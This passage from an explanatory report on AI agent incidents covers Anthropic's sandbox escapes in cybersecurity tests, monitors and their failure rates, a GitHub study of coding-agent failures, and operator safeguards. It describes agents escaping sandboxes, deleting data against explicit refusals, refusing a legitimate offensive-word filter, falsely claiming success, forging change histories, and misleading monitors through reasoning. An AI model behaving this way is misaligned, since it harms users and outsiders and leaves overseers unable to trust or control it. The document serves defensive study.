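### Pauses, monitors and reassigned staff

After the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and, for a shorter time, its own tests of them. It also paused, for several weeks, the riskier exercises in which unreleased models practise tasks during training. By 31 August, both kinds of test and most of the exercises had resumed, though some exercises still needed a manual review. By then, Anthropic had also set rules for the outside organisations that test its models with reduced safeguards.

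The main addition was a monitor that works during a run. If an agent aggressively probes the limits of its environment or unexpectedly obtains internet access, the monitor blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. This would have cut the detection delay from months to moments. The monitor reliably caught the incidents when Anthropic tested it on them. That test was necessary but easy, because the designers already knew what to look for.

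Existing safeguards did less well. Claude Code's automatic check, which reviews an agent's proposed actions, would have blocked 66 percent of the agent's actions in the Mythos 5 incident and 55 percent in the Opus 4.7 incident, but only 7 percent in the one with the internal research model. The trials also showed that a separate monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards, was weakest on the Mythos 5 incident, the one that now worries Anthropic most. It flagged only about 1 percent of the actions and would probably have missed the incident. Anthropic is revising that monitor and has added another in the meantime.

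None of these measures was aimed at mistakes like the one in Philadelphia. The new monitor checks for unexpected internet access, but Haiku 4.5 was supposed to be online. In October Anthropic also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these".

Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new product features. It began this effort in early April, more than three months before it discovered the incidents, because its models had become attractive targets for attackers and its own use of agents was growing quickly. Most teams had finished by early summer.

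The effort improved the company's defences, for example by blocking outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. But in the month it began, a test agent reached an outside organisation from an environment that the effort did not cover. Anthropic writes that it missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It had been strengthening the systems that attackers might target, while the agents that could attack someone else were running on a partner's machines.

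Also in April, Anthropic began a similar effort on training and froze changes to its practice exercises for about a month. It flagged more than 10 percent of them for faults such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Anthropic suspects that such faults teach models to push past limits, and that some remained and contributed to the incidents. In some cases, the automated monitors had flagged a faulty exercise, but a human reviewer dismissed the warning as a false alarm.

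### What outside reviewers have found

Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of the four incidents. The agreement runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend it, and gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees may also share confidential information with the investigators. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October the company gave METR's researchers the same access to internal systems as its employees. Such access makes it harder for a company to hide a problem, but working inside the company may also make a reviewer less independent.

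No findings from the investigation appear to be public yet. METR's October publication, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), is on a different subject and assesses part of a risk report from August. The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight and based only on that report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it redacted nothing and METR did not change its conclusions. Reviewers who see only a company's own report can find weak arguments in it, but they can't discover an incident the company has left out.

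The most substantial outside evidence about Mythos 5 comes from AISI, which is independent of Anthropic. Like Anthropic, AISI found that the model gave invalid justifications. But AISI was investigating an accident in its own test, so it had an interest in how much of the blame fell on the model. It has said it also intends to have METR review the incident. Irregular told Axios in July that it was conducting its own investigation. For the four incidents in Irregular's environments, outsiders still have to rely mainly on Anthropic's reports and the Mythos 5 transcript that Anthropic has released.

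## What the failures have in common and where they differ

The incidents above may not be typical of agent failures, because journalists and operators wrote about them for being dramatic or embarrassing. The broadest count available comes from Al Hasan and Biswas, who collected developers' GitHub complaints about AI coding tools. The study covers only one kind of work, but its 547 confirmed failures are enough to show that the events at Replit and PocketOS were not isolated accidents.

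### How 16,586 complaints became 547 failures

The researchers started with 19 AI coding systems. They dropped six whose complaint pages mostly covered problems such as display bugs, and collected 16,586 issues from the other 13. Three language models voted on which issues described a safety failure, which left 789. Three people then read those and removed setup errors, ordinary bugs and requests for new features that the writers had presented as safety concerns.

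To sort the remaining 547, the first author listed failure types from research papers and a first batch of 118 issues. Two other annotators practised on 100 issues and then labelled two test batches independently. An issue could get several labels. The annotators' agreement with the first author, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.93 on one batch and 1.00 on the other. Kappa corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1. The annotators settled disagreements by discussion.

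High agreement among the annotators shows that the labels are clear, but the complaints themselves may still be inaccurate. The annotators worked from developers' posts, which rarely include a full log, and the paper describes no attempt to reproduce the failures.

The annotators also rated severity on a five-point scale. They rated 150 incidents critical, meaning immediate and irreversible harm, and 176 high, meaning severe damage that would take a lot of work to repair. Together these make up about 60 percent of the incidents. Data loss occurred in 170 incidents and a security breach in 101.

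### The main error modes

The study distinguishes 33 error modes, which are recurring ways that agents go wrong. These are the most common, with an example of each.

| Error mode | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking an explicit instruction | 221 | Editing a configuration file after an order to change no existing code |
| Destructive action | 134 | Deleting 3,421 lines of working code in an eight-hour session |
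| Bypassing authorisation | 100 | Getting out of the permitted folder and editing another project's files |
| Losing track of context | 89 | Proposing to rebuild a working login system because of eight-day-old notes |
| Claiming work it had not done | 86 | Reporting that it had restored a file when it had not |
| Forging evidence | 53 | Inventing a history of code changes after a crash |
| Presenting unchecked work as sound | 50 | Calling code ready for use despite 16 serious security holes |
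| Exposing secrets | 44 | Sending passwords from a local file to an outside service's logs |

Three of these modes involve misleading reports, and the paper counts 189 incidents across them. Because one incident can have several labels, the number of distinct incidents may be lower. The paper calls unsupported claims "deception", but the word describes only what the agent wrote, not any intention behind it. Misleading reports make every other error mode harder to catch. *ClawSafety* (2026), a study of attacks on personal agents, draws the same conclusion from the OpenClaw laboratory experiment and warns that safety audits can go wrong if they rely on agents' own reports.

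In the example of exposed secrets, a developer asked the agent to find out why a web service was returning an authorisation error. The agent searched the developer's computer for credentials, found some in a settings file and put them into a request. The agent at PocketOS also responded to a credential problem by looking for another credential. Operators should plan for this behaviour wherever an agent can reach usable credentials.

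More than 65 percent of the incidents happened during bug fixing or setup and configuration, both of which require an agent to change things. About 65 percent of the bug-fixing failures and 68 percent of the setup failures were of high or critical severity. Documentation work accounted for 46 incidents and optimisation for 18, and more than half of those were less severe.

Al Hasan and Biswas also conclude that agents which can't finish a task tend to make unauthorised changes or report false success instead of stopping. Their data can't establish this, because nobody has a reason to complain about an agent that stops and asks for help. Their analysis of causes is weaker than their count of events. They attribute 244 incidents to agents giving a user's restrictions too little weight, but some of the quotations they cite as support are agents' confessions, such as "I tried to blame the user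 instead of admitting I broke it." Such confessions are poor evidence of the cause, as they were at PocketOS.

### A failure that raised no alarm

The developer who received a $2,400 cloud bill after six months had a dataset of only 35 megabytes, about as much as ten phone photos. The agent did not check the size of the data, the prices or what the developer already had, and it set up several unnecessary duplicate services. Every step worked, so there was no error message, and the agent appeared to have done its job. The database alone cost $375 a month, so a spending alert set at $50 would have gone off within about four days.

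Only two of the 547 incidents are labelled as overspending of this kind. The count is probably low because people report what they notice, and a deleted project is much easier to notice than an oversized database. The paper acknowledges that complaint pages favour visible, severe failures. Its 60 percent share of high and critical incidents is therefore probably too high for failures in general, and silent failures are probably undercounted.

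### Why complaints give no failure rate

The study cannot give a failure rate because it has no count of how often developers used the tools. The 547 failures would be about one in 18,000 tasks if developers gave the agents ten million tasks in that period, and one in 1.8 million if they gave them a billion. Many failures also never reach GitHub, and the language models that filtered the complaints may have discarded some real failures.

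The same gap affects comparisons between tasks. If bug fixing and setup made up 65 percent of all the work, then 65 percent of the failures would make them no riskier than other tasks. Al Hasan and Biswas say this in their discussion of limitations, but elsewhere they write that letting an agent change code "significantly increases the likelihood" of a breakdown. That is plausible, since an agent must be able to change things to delete them, but their count doesn't measure that likelihood.

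The study also can't rank products or reveal a trend. Many of the complaints concern Claude Code, which the authors attribute to its popularity and busy complaint page. The number of labels the annotators assigned roughly doubled from 47 in June 2025 to 100 in July, but this may only be because more people had started using agents.

### The cases side by side

The next table compares ten incidents from the earlier sections. It leaves out the OpenClaw laboratory study because its researchers were trying to make the agents fail and watching for failures.

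| Case | Limit that should have held | What failed | Who noticed | Detection delay | Who bore the cost | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Village, December 2025 | Condition that recipients confirm their appreciation | Agents counted sent emails instead | Recipients | Up to four days | Recipients | Prompt rule against unsolicited email |
| Project Vend, first phase | Instruction to make a profit | Agent quoted prices below cost | Customers and staff | Often short | Anthropic | Required price research, with cost records |
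| Replit | Code freeze declared in the prompt | Agent could reach the live database | The user, Lemkin | Probably under a day | Lemkin, until the data came back | Separate development database |
| PocketOS | Prompt rules and a token meant for web domains | Token also allowed deletions | The founder, Crane | Ten minutes at most | PocketOS, rental companies and renters | 48-hour delay on deletions |
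| Amazon, December 2025 | Engineer's role and a second person's approval | Role was too broad and engineers were exempt from approval | Not public | Not public | Users of one billing tool in China | Peer review and training |
| Amazon's shop, March 2026 | Two-person approval of changes | People skipped it; in another incident, an engineer followed outdated AI advice | Not public | Not public | Shoppers and Amazon | 90 days of stricter review |
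| Summer Yue's inbox | Instruction to wait for permission | Agent deleted email without it | Yue | Minutes | Yue | Stopping the agent at the computer |
| Attack on Scott Shambaugh | Line in the agent's character file | Agent published the attack | Shambaugh | Unclear | Shambaugh | Instruction to be more professional |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | Sealed test environment | Environment was online | Anthropic | Three to seven months | Outside organisations | Stopping the tests |
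| False tip to Philadelphia police | List of forbidden actions | List did not mention forms | Anthropic | Up to 81 days | Police | Turning off live internet access |

Some entries are less certain than they look. TechBriefly (2026) reports that Yue's agent deleted more than 200 emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* states only that it reportedly tried to delete them. In the Shambaugh case, the entries for the limit and the remedy depend on an anonymous operator's account.

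Operators usually noticed quickly when their own agent harmed them. Yue was watching her inbox as it emptied, and Crane was in touch with Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. The longest delays occurred when an agent harmed people or organisations that had no contact with its operator. The $2,400 bill is an exception, since the developer was the victim but took six months to notice.

### Limits in words and permissions broader than the task

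In six of the ten cases, the main limit existed only in words: AI Village, Project Vend, Replit, Yue's inbox, the attack on Shambaugh and the police tip. The study's most common type of error, breaking an explicit instruction, also fits this explanation. The explanation does not fit Amazon's December outage, where the known problems were the engineer's role and the missing second approval. It also fits Anthropic's cybersecurity tests poorly, because their prompt contained no rule against using the internet.

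Replacing a prompt rule with a limit in software would have helped in most of the six failures. The study's 100 authorisation bypasses show that software limits can fail too. In one incident, a developer was building a filter to keep offensive usernames off a website. The agent treated the list of offensive words as a violation of its own policies and proposed changing the code. The developer chose "No", but the agent deleted the code anyway. If the software only passed that answer to the model, the approval step depended on the model obeying it, just as a prompt rule does.

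Excessive permissions explain even more of the failures in the table. Permissions count as excessive here if the agent could have done its assigned job with less access. A looser definition could fit any accident, because someone can always say afterward that the agent should not have been able to cause it. Yue's agent could have suggested deletions with read-only access, PocketOS's agent did not need to delete anything in production, and Replit's agent could have tested the app on a copy of the data.

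This explanation doesn't fit Project Vend. Claudius needed permission to set prices because it was running a shop, but it set them badly. A minimum price in the checkout would have helped, but it would have limited how Claudius used that permission rather than removing it. AI Village falls in between, because its agents needed email for some goals but didn't need the freedom to email whoever they chose.

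Broad permissions are common partly because they save effort. Abdelwahab admits that the "path of least resistance" at Railway led to a token with more access than the work needed. An operator in a hurry will usually accept the access suggested on the setup page, so the company that designs the page shares responsibility for the result.

### One layer of defence and unread logs

Anthropic has said that its cybersecurity tests relied largely on a single layer, the configuration of the environment. PocketOS seemed to have several layers, since it had written rules, a staging environment and backups. But the token worked in both staging and production, and the backups were in the volume that the agent deleted, so one request got past all of them. Besides counting safeguards, an operator therefore has to ask whether a single mistake could defeat several of them at once.

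A single layer of protection can fail many times before anyone gets hurt. When Anthropic reviewed its other internal tests, it found various sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, none of which compromised an outside system. Without that review, the company could have concluded from the lack of harm that its sandboxes worked.

Lemkin and Crane were lucky to have a second layer of protection, the copies their hosting companies had deliberately kept. Amazon also had a second layer but had exempted the engineers from it. The failure at AI Village had little to do with having only one layer, since nothing restricted whom the agents could email.

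Much of the delay in Anthropic's cases came from unread logs, and reading the April transcripts promptly could have prevented the later break-ins. At AI Village, the logs were public and Sage had published an analysis of the autumn emails, but it failed to act on what it had read. At PocketOS, the deletion took nine seconds, so reading logs could not have prevented it. Reading logs limits harm that builds up or repeats, but preventing a single irreversible action requires a restriction set in advance.

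### Changed conditions, other people's costs and pressure to adopt

Some agents behaved acceptably until their operators changed something. The UK's AI Security Institute kept open internet access in its tests while it moved to stronger models, and its agents then targeted real people. At AI Village, a new goal of performing as many acts of kindness as possible led to many more emails reaching people. Yue kept the same model and goal but gave the agent more email. Operators should treat a larger dataset as a change too, even though it may not feel like one.

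This explains little about the other cases. PocketOS's agent was doing routine work, and Claudius set bad prices from the beginning.

Outsiders suffered at least part of the harm in seven of the ten cases. Crane wrote that some of PocketOS's customers "literally cannot operate their businesses without us", yet they had no control over which token its agent could find. An operator who isn't harmed by a mistake has less reason to prevent it. But Lemkin, Yue and the developer with the cloud bill had good reason to be careful, and they made similar mistakes. Who is harmed seems to matter more for how quickly the operator responds. Yue ran to her computer within minutes, while the agent that attacked Shambaugh stayed online for six days.

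Pressure to adopt AI quickly is the least well supported of these explanations. The best candidate is Amazon, which had reportedly set a target for weekly use of Kiro. Roytburg notes that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told staff in June 2025 that efficiency gains from AI would let the company employ fewer people. Roytburg also cites an analysis of 164,000 workers by the software company ActivTrak, in which time for uninterrupted work, which careful review requires, fell by 9 percent after people adopted AI tools. But no public document shows that the target led an engineer to give Kiro a job it should not have had, and the 5 March outage, by far the more damaging of the two with published figures, reportedly had no link to AI. Sage and the first phase of Project Vend were experiments that could have waited another month for better safeguards.

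### The hindsight objection

Anyone who reads about an accident already knows which precaution would have prevented it, but the operator had to choose among dozens. Most of them would never have mattered, and each would have taken time or money. On this view, calling a mistake "avoidable" is unfair because it judges the operator by information that only became available later.

The research literature gives this objection some support. Al Hasan and Biswas also reviewed conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found 185 on relevant failures of AI-generated code. Only two dealt with breaking a user's instructions, and none with destructive actions or bypassed authorisation. An operator who prepared by reading these papers would have learned more about copyright violations and invented software packages than about deleted databases.

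A usable test therefore has to rely only on what the operator could have known. A mistake was avoidable if a safeguard that was known and practical at the time would have stopped the harm. The operator does not need to have foreseen the exact accident. Deciding whether the safeguard was practical means counting every occasion on which it would have slowed the agent down, not just the one that ended badly.

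PocketOS lost access to its data, and a nightly copy at a second hosting company could have been worth buying even if PocketOS had never used an agent. Suppose, using invented figures, that the copy costs $300 a year and losing the database would cost $100,000. If a disk failure, a careless employee or anything else destroys the database once in 100 years, the expected loss is $1,000 a year, more than three times the price of the copy. The same reasoning applies to a separate test database at Replit and to checking whether Anthropic's sealed environment could open a public web page.

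By December, Sage knew that its AI Village agents sent false and unwanted emails in bulk. The agents counted 157 acts of kindness in the first four days, and a person spending two minutes reviewing each would have needed about five hours. A reviewer might have approved some unwelcome messages, but would probably have noticed that the plan was turning into a mass mailing. The first emails to charities in October are harder to judge, because Sage had less evidence then of what its agents would do with an open-ended goal.

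It isn't clear that an obvious safeguard would have prevented every mistake. Nobody knows why Claudius started claiming to wear a blazer, so nobody can name a safeguard that would have prevented it. Few people would have thought to check a snack shop's plan for an onion contract against a 1958 law. Requiring approval might not have stopped the attack on Shambaugh, because the agent's operator might have approved the post without reading it. A safeguard probably would have prevented Amazon's December outage, because the company already required a second approval from other engineers, but what Kiro was trying to repair is not public.

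### The better-models objection

A second objection is that the mistakes, though avoidable, will disappear as models improve, so elaborate safeguards will soon be a waste of effort. Tests do show improvement. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report about its model Claude Mythos Preview, gives the model's failure rate on one test of reckless behaviour as 0.8 percent, compared with 25.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. In another test, set in Claude Code, the testers wrote the beginning of the model's output. There, Mythos Preview took destructive actions in 18 to 25 percent of cases, compared with 40 to 48 percent for Opus 4.6.

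Losing track of context accounted for 16 of the 99 labels on GitHub complaints from October 2025 but only 7 of the 179 from December, which may be a sign of progress. Al Hasan and Biswas suggest that models able to process longer texts may be responsible, though they can't confirm this because many complaints don't name the model version. In the later experiments on compaction, newer models still had the problem, so at best it had become rarer.

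Progress has not been steady. Mythos 5 did far worse than several older models in Anthropic's simulated exercises. An operator who replaced one of those older models with Mythos 5 and removed a safeguard, assuming that newer meant safer, would have made things much worse. Anthropic urged early users of Mythos Preview not to deploy it without monitoring, despite its good scores.

Older models also stay in use after better ones appear, because they are cheap and fast enough for simple jobs. The false tip to the Philadelphia police came from Claude Haiku 4.5, at a company that had far more capable models.

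Using better models will not fix flaws in the surrounding software. Al Hasan and Biswas attributed nine of the 15 incidents they examined to the model and six to the surrounding software. Even if the sample were purely random, the software's true share could be anywhere from about 20 to 64 percent, and the sample covered only the three most frequent causes. The split is therefore very rough, but it gives no reason to expect the software's share to be negligible. *ClawSafety* adds that filtering agents' input will not be enough to fix the OpenClaw failures that Shapira and colleagues called fundamental.

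The number of failures also depends on how much people use agents. If a new model fails one-tenth as often but operators give it 20 times as many tasks, there will be twice as many failures. According to the notes on Mythos Preview, Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of the model's outputs. At that rate, one person probably wouldn't see an attempt in an afternoon of work, but a million outputs could include almost 100.

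More capable agents can also do more damage with the same bad idea, as AI Village's agents did after one of them became able to find real email addresses.

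## What operators can do now, and the evidence for it

Every safeguard takes time or money, so an operator needs some idea of how much each one helps. Researchers have tested a few in experiments. For most of the others, the best evidence is an incident that the safeguard would have stopped, which shows that it can help but not how often it will. The case for the rest depends on judgement.

### A named person, and an experiment with teams of agents

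When several people or companies run an agent together, one named person should be responsible for it and have the power to stop it. This takes a small part of that person's week and keeps everyone from assuming that somebody else has checked, a mistake Anthropic and Irregular apparently made. The experiment closest to testing this used agents instead of people.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked a single agent and a team of nine agents running on the same model to write a program that decides, from hospital records, which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, sending one home costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. This was impossible because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis,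 and treating only 27 of them, the minimum required, while sending everyone else home costs an average of $1,445. The researchers measured safety as the share of cases the finished program caught.

The teams wrote less safe programs than single agents did. On Claude Mythos Preview, the team scored 59 percentage points lower than the single agent. On Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 the gap was about 35 points, and on two less capable models it was 5 points or less. Each team had a manager and eight coders, who each worked on one part of the program. Often nobody ran the whole program on real data, and agents that saw it missing patients were less likely to fix it. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84 percent of the gap, though the researchers observed these behaviours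 without controlling them.

Telling every coder it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety did not reliably close the gap, and neither did having the agents review each other's work. The next table shows how much other changes raised the safety score compared with an unchanged team, averaged over five Claude models. In the second task, the agents built a program that recommends news articles, and safety meant keeping out misinformation.

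| Change | Sepsis program (points) | News program (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat for all agents | +12.5 (could be chance) | +4.3 |
| One coder named as safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 (could be chance) |
| Safety document from the manager | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead and document together | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| A single agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

The safety lead could change any file, whoever had written it. The manager set out safety requirements for the whole system in the document before dividing up the work. Most of the group chat's gain on the sepsis task came from one model, Mythos Preview. The safety lead alone barely improved the news program, so only the combination looks dependable. The researchers tested only Claude models. The goals conflicted by design, so a safer program always did worse on cost or readership.

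Operators who run agents in teams can easily adopt both measures. The experiment is only an analogy for human staff, but it suggests giving the named person real authority, such as the power to revoke the agent's passwords. A general reminder that safety is everyone's job would probably help much less.

### Permissions, test copies and backups

Before launch, the operator should list what the task requires and remove every other permission. An agent that drafts replies, for example, needs to read email but not send it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) covers 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Its findings favour permissions over prompt rules. In 38 reports, the model ignored an explicit instruction. In 28, the software had dropped the instruction while shortening a long session, and even a better model can't follow a rule that is no longer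 in its input. Like the GitHub complaints, these reports give no failure rate.

Permissions have gaps too. In 77 of the reports, limits on the agent's built-in tools did not cover typed commands that could do the same thing. A limit at the destination avoids this problem. For example, the hosting company's server could reject every deletion from the agent's account, however the command is worded.

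Narrow permissions take time to set up and sometimes block legitimate work. Zhong and colleagues found that sandboxes could stop an agent from running tests or building a program, and that repeated requests to work outside the sandbox led users to turn the sandbox off. It is probably better to start with narrow access and widen it when a task fails because the agent lacks a permission.

Separate test and production systems protect live data from mistakes during testing, but someone has to pay for the second copy and keep it similar to the first. The evidence for separation comes from incidents, mainly the one at Replit. The separation fails if the agent can find a password that works in both systems, as happened at PocketOS. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives several examples of agents' misbehaviour from an internal log, including a related one in which an agent tried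 to alter the structure of a production database.

Backups limit the damage when other safeguards fail. Among the reports whose outcome Zhong and colleagues could determine, 40 percent involved a permanent loss, and in another 29 percent the user recovered only with considerable effort. A backup needs storage space and an afternoon to rehearse the recovery, and it has to be kept somewhere the agent has no password for. It can't undo a sent email or make a leaked password secret again.

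Zhong and colleagues also built an alternative called YoloFS, which keeps an agent's changes to files in a waiting area until the user accepts them. It also shows the agent what each command changed so that the agent can undo mistakes. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, agents took the damage to be part of the job, but the user could still reject it. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99 percent of the time, as often as without YoloFS, and interrupted the user less. The designers tested their own system, and the set of destructive tasks was small, but the main protection does not depend on the agent's judgement, because the original files stay intact until the user accepts the changes. YoloFS covers only files, so it would not have protected PocketOS's database at Railway.

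### Anthropic's rules for outside testers

An operator also has to check that the limits exist. As Axios reported, a misunderstanding between two companies connected Anthropic's supposedly sealed tests to the internet. A month after disclosing this, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to a set of practices that Anthropic also follows. The practices don't apply to ordinary customers, but most would be useful to anyone who runs an agent in a sandbox.

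By default, testers should run the agent in a hardened sandbox with no internet access. Its only outside connection should be to the model, and the keys for that connection should stay outside the sandbox, where the agent can't copy or misuse them. Testers should verify this configuration before every evaluation, because the earlier incidents began with an unverified configuration. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic works with the tester to determine whether the tester can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its permitted scope.

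Before a series of runs, operators should have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox. It first examines the configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. The test should run under close human supervision, without an internet connection and ideally inside a second sandbox. Even a correctly configured sandbox can have an unknown flaw, and OpenAI's models escaped theirs through one. A series may include thousands of runs, and the model could find such a flaw in any of them, so Anthropic recommends probing at length beforehand. This is the most expensive of the rules, and probably excessive for a shop whose agent answers customers' emails.

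Testers should also confirm that the task is solvable, and a trial run is usually enough. When a target is offline or a task is impossible, agents often look for another way to finish, which can take them outside the permitted scope. Anthropic's incidents support this rule, as do its reruns, in which an agent that could give up without penalty often did. Ordinary operators can't guarantee that every customer's request has a solution, so they should give the agent an acceptable way to report failure.

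Every prompt should specify the targets, the permitted actions and the limits on network use. Anthropic wants testers to phrase these as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access". An agent that has only been told it has no access is left with no rule to follow if it finds a connection.

Anthropic's reruns of the Opus 4.7 incident support this rule. A note that access was prohibited kept the agent away from the real company, while further proof that the company was real made little difference. Such a note is easy to add, but it can't replace the sandbox because it is still a prompt rule, and other reruns showed that the effect of a reminder can fade within a few steps.

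Finally, testers should monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during each run. They must give the monitor the scope of the exercise, presumably because a permitted attack and a forbidden one can look the same. If a run goes out of scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the exercise, because reviewing a log the next day is too late to prevent harm. Anthropic describes no inspections of whether testers follow the rules, so much depends on trusting them to do so.

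### Approval fatigue

Once the agent is running, a person should approve irreversible actions and first contact with outsiders. This can stop a mistaken refund or an unwanted email before it goes out, but it takes up the approver's attention. Claude Code's users accept 93 percent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's account of auto mode. Most of those requests may deserve approval, but someone who almost always clicks "yes" can easily stop reading them, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue.

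Approval habits also change with experience. Anthropic's February 2026 data showed that experienced users skipped manual approval more often than new users but interrupted the agent more often. Claude Code requires approval by default, so some of the drop in manual approval may only mean that people had found the setting to change it. Humans were involved in 67 percent of tool calls on the most complex tasks, compared with 87 percent on the simplest. Anthropic concludes that people should be able to intervene when it matters but do not have to approve every action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may come from fatigue and deadline pressure rather than growing trust.

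Many developers who carefully review an agent's code still approve some of its actions without looking closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 67 percent of the others, a difference small enough to be chance. Knowing about the risks did not seem to help. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice, 70 percent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents, but the survey can't show what caused it. Developers who inspected a line-by-line comparison of the agent's changes were less likely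 to approve destructive commands without a close look, perhaps because they had something concrete to check.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who reviewed every action blocked 59.6 percent of these overreaching actions and spent 142 seconds in total. When a model screened the actions first and passed on only ten, people blocked 53.9 percent in 120 seconds.

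A third group set standing rules for spending money, sending messages, deleting things and reading private data, but blocked only about 40 percent of the agent's excessive actions. Such rules help only if people are willing to decide in advance what to allow, and this group chose "ask me" for 114 of its 140 rules. When the agent asked about excessive actions, they approved two-thirds of them.

Fatigue is unlikely to explain all of this, because 18 requests are not many. Some of the excessive actions looked helpful, and 88 percent of the people asked to approve each action let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. Nothing real was at stake in the simulation, so people may be more careful with their own money. Still, an approval request should probably show what the user asked for, so the approver can compare it with the proposed action. *Let the Agent Do It?* also recommends showing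 whether an action is recoverable.

### Fewer approvals

Operators can reduce approval fatigue by having agents ask for approval less often. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientific computing where agents can read anything they need and edit files in the user's project folders without asking. They need approval to submit any job to the computing system or to write anywhere else in the user's home directory, where a change could alter the agent's own permissions. The design is sensible, but it rests only on judgement, because the paper gives no accident figures.

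Operators can also approve a whole plan at once. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the coding agent Devin requests approval for its plan and again for the finished code. This suits work that the operator can inspect before it takes effect. It is less suitable for emails, because a plan to "contact ten suppliers" does not show what the agent will write. For contact with outsiders, the approver should see the recipient and the full message, as Sage's staff now do.

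Operators can also have a second model review an agent's actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, a model checks riskier actions and blocks those that the user did not authorise. It wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17 percent of 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond what the user had authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. Because agents often try another route after a refusal, auto mode stops the agent and calls a person after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session. Anthropic advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review on critical systems.

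### What approval costs: an example

The figures in this example are invented, though two are based on real measurements. An agent takes 1,000 actions a day, 250 days a year. Eight of each day's actions are irreversible, which matches the 0.8 percent that Anthropic found among its customers' agents. One irreversible action in 10,000 is a destructive mistake that costs $50,000. The agent takes 2,000 irreversible actions a year, so the operator can expect one such mistake every five years and an average loss of $10,000 a year.

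A reviewer costs $60 an hour. If the reviewer has to approve every action, they spend eight seconds on each, about as long as Yan's participants did, and catch 60 percent of the mistakes. If they approve only the irreversible actions, they can spend a minute on each and catch 80 percent.

| What needs approval | Requests per day | Reviewer's cost per year | Expected loss per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
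| Nothing | 0 | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Every action | 1,000 | $33,333 | $4,000 | $37,333 |
| Irreversible actions only | 8 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 |

Approving every action costs more than three times as much as the mistakes would cost without approval. Approving only the irreversible actions is the cheapest option, and it would cover its cost even if the reviewer caught only slightly more than 20 percent of the mistakes.

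The size of the loss matters more. If a mistake cost $5,000, the expected loss without approval would be only $1,000 a year, and even eight approval requests a day would cost more than they saved. A good backup can reduce the loss from deleted data that much. If a mistake would ruin the company, the expected loss understates the danger, because the company might not survive the first mistake.

The example also assumes that the software can recognise which actions are irreversible. At PocketOS, the deletion was a single web request sent with an ordinary program, and a filter might have let it through. An operator should also include harm to outsiders. Otherwise the calculation will favour sending unchecked emails to strangers, because most of the harm from an unwanted email falls on the recipient.

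### Spending limits, live monitoring and a tested stop

A spending limit prevents slow losses like the $2,400 cloud bill, and it can also stop an agent when other controls fail. In the fourth of Anthropic's incidents, the agent tried repeatedly to quit, but its exit command did not work. The run ended only when the agent used up its token budget, the amount of text it was allowed to process. A limit takes almost no effort to set, though it will sometimes cut off useful work. The bank or cloud provider should enforce it, because an agent can misread a budget stated in its prompt. The evidence for spending limits comes entirely from incidents.

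Live monitoring can stop harm that builds up over many steps, but it takes computing time and causes false alarms. In auto mode, a quick first check wrongly flags 8.5 percent of ordinary actions and misses 6.6 percent of dangerous ones. A slower second check cuts false alarms to 0.4 percent but raises misses to 17 percent. An operator whose agent moves money may accept more false alarms to get fewer misses than one whose agent edits drafts.

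Anthropic's tests also show that an agent's written reasoning can mislead a monitor. One monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the agent's reasoning described everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 percent of actions, up from about 1 percent. In the incident with the internal research model, however, the monitor caught the problem only because the agent had written that it was causing harm. Running a monitor both with and without the reasoning is therefore worthwhile. Anthropic tested these monitors on only three incidents, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere.

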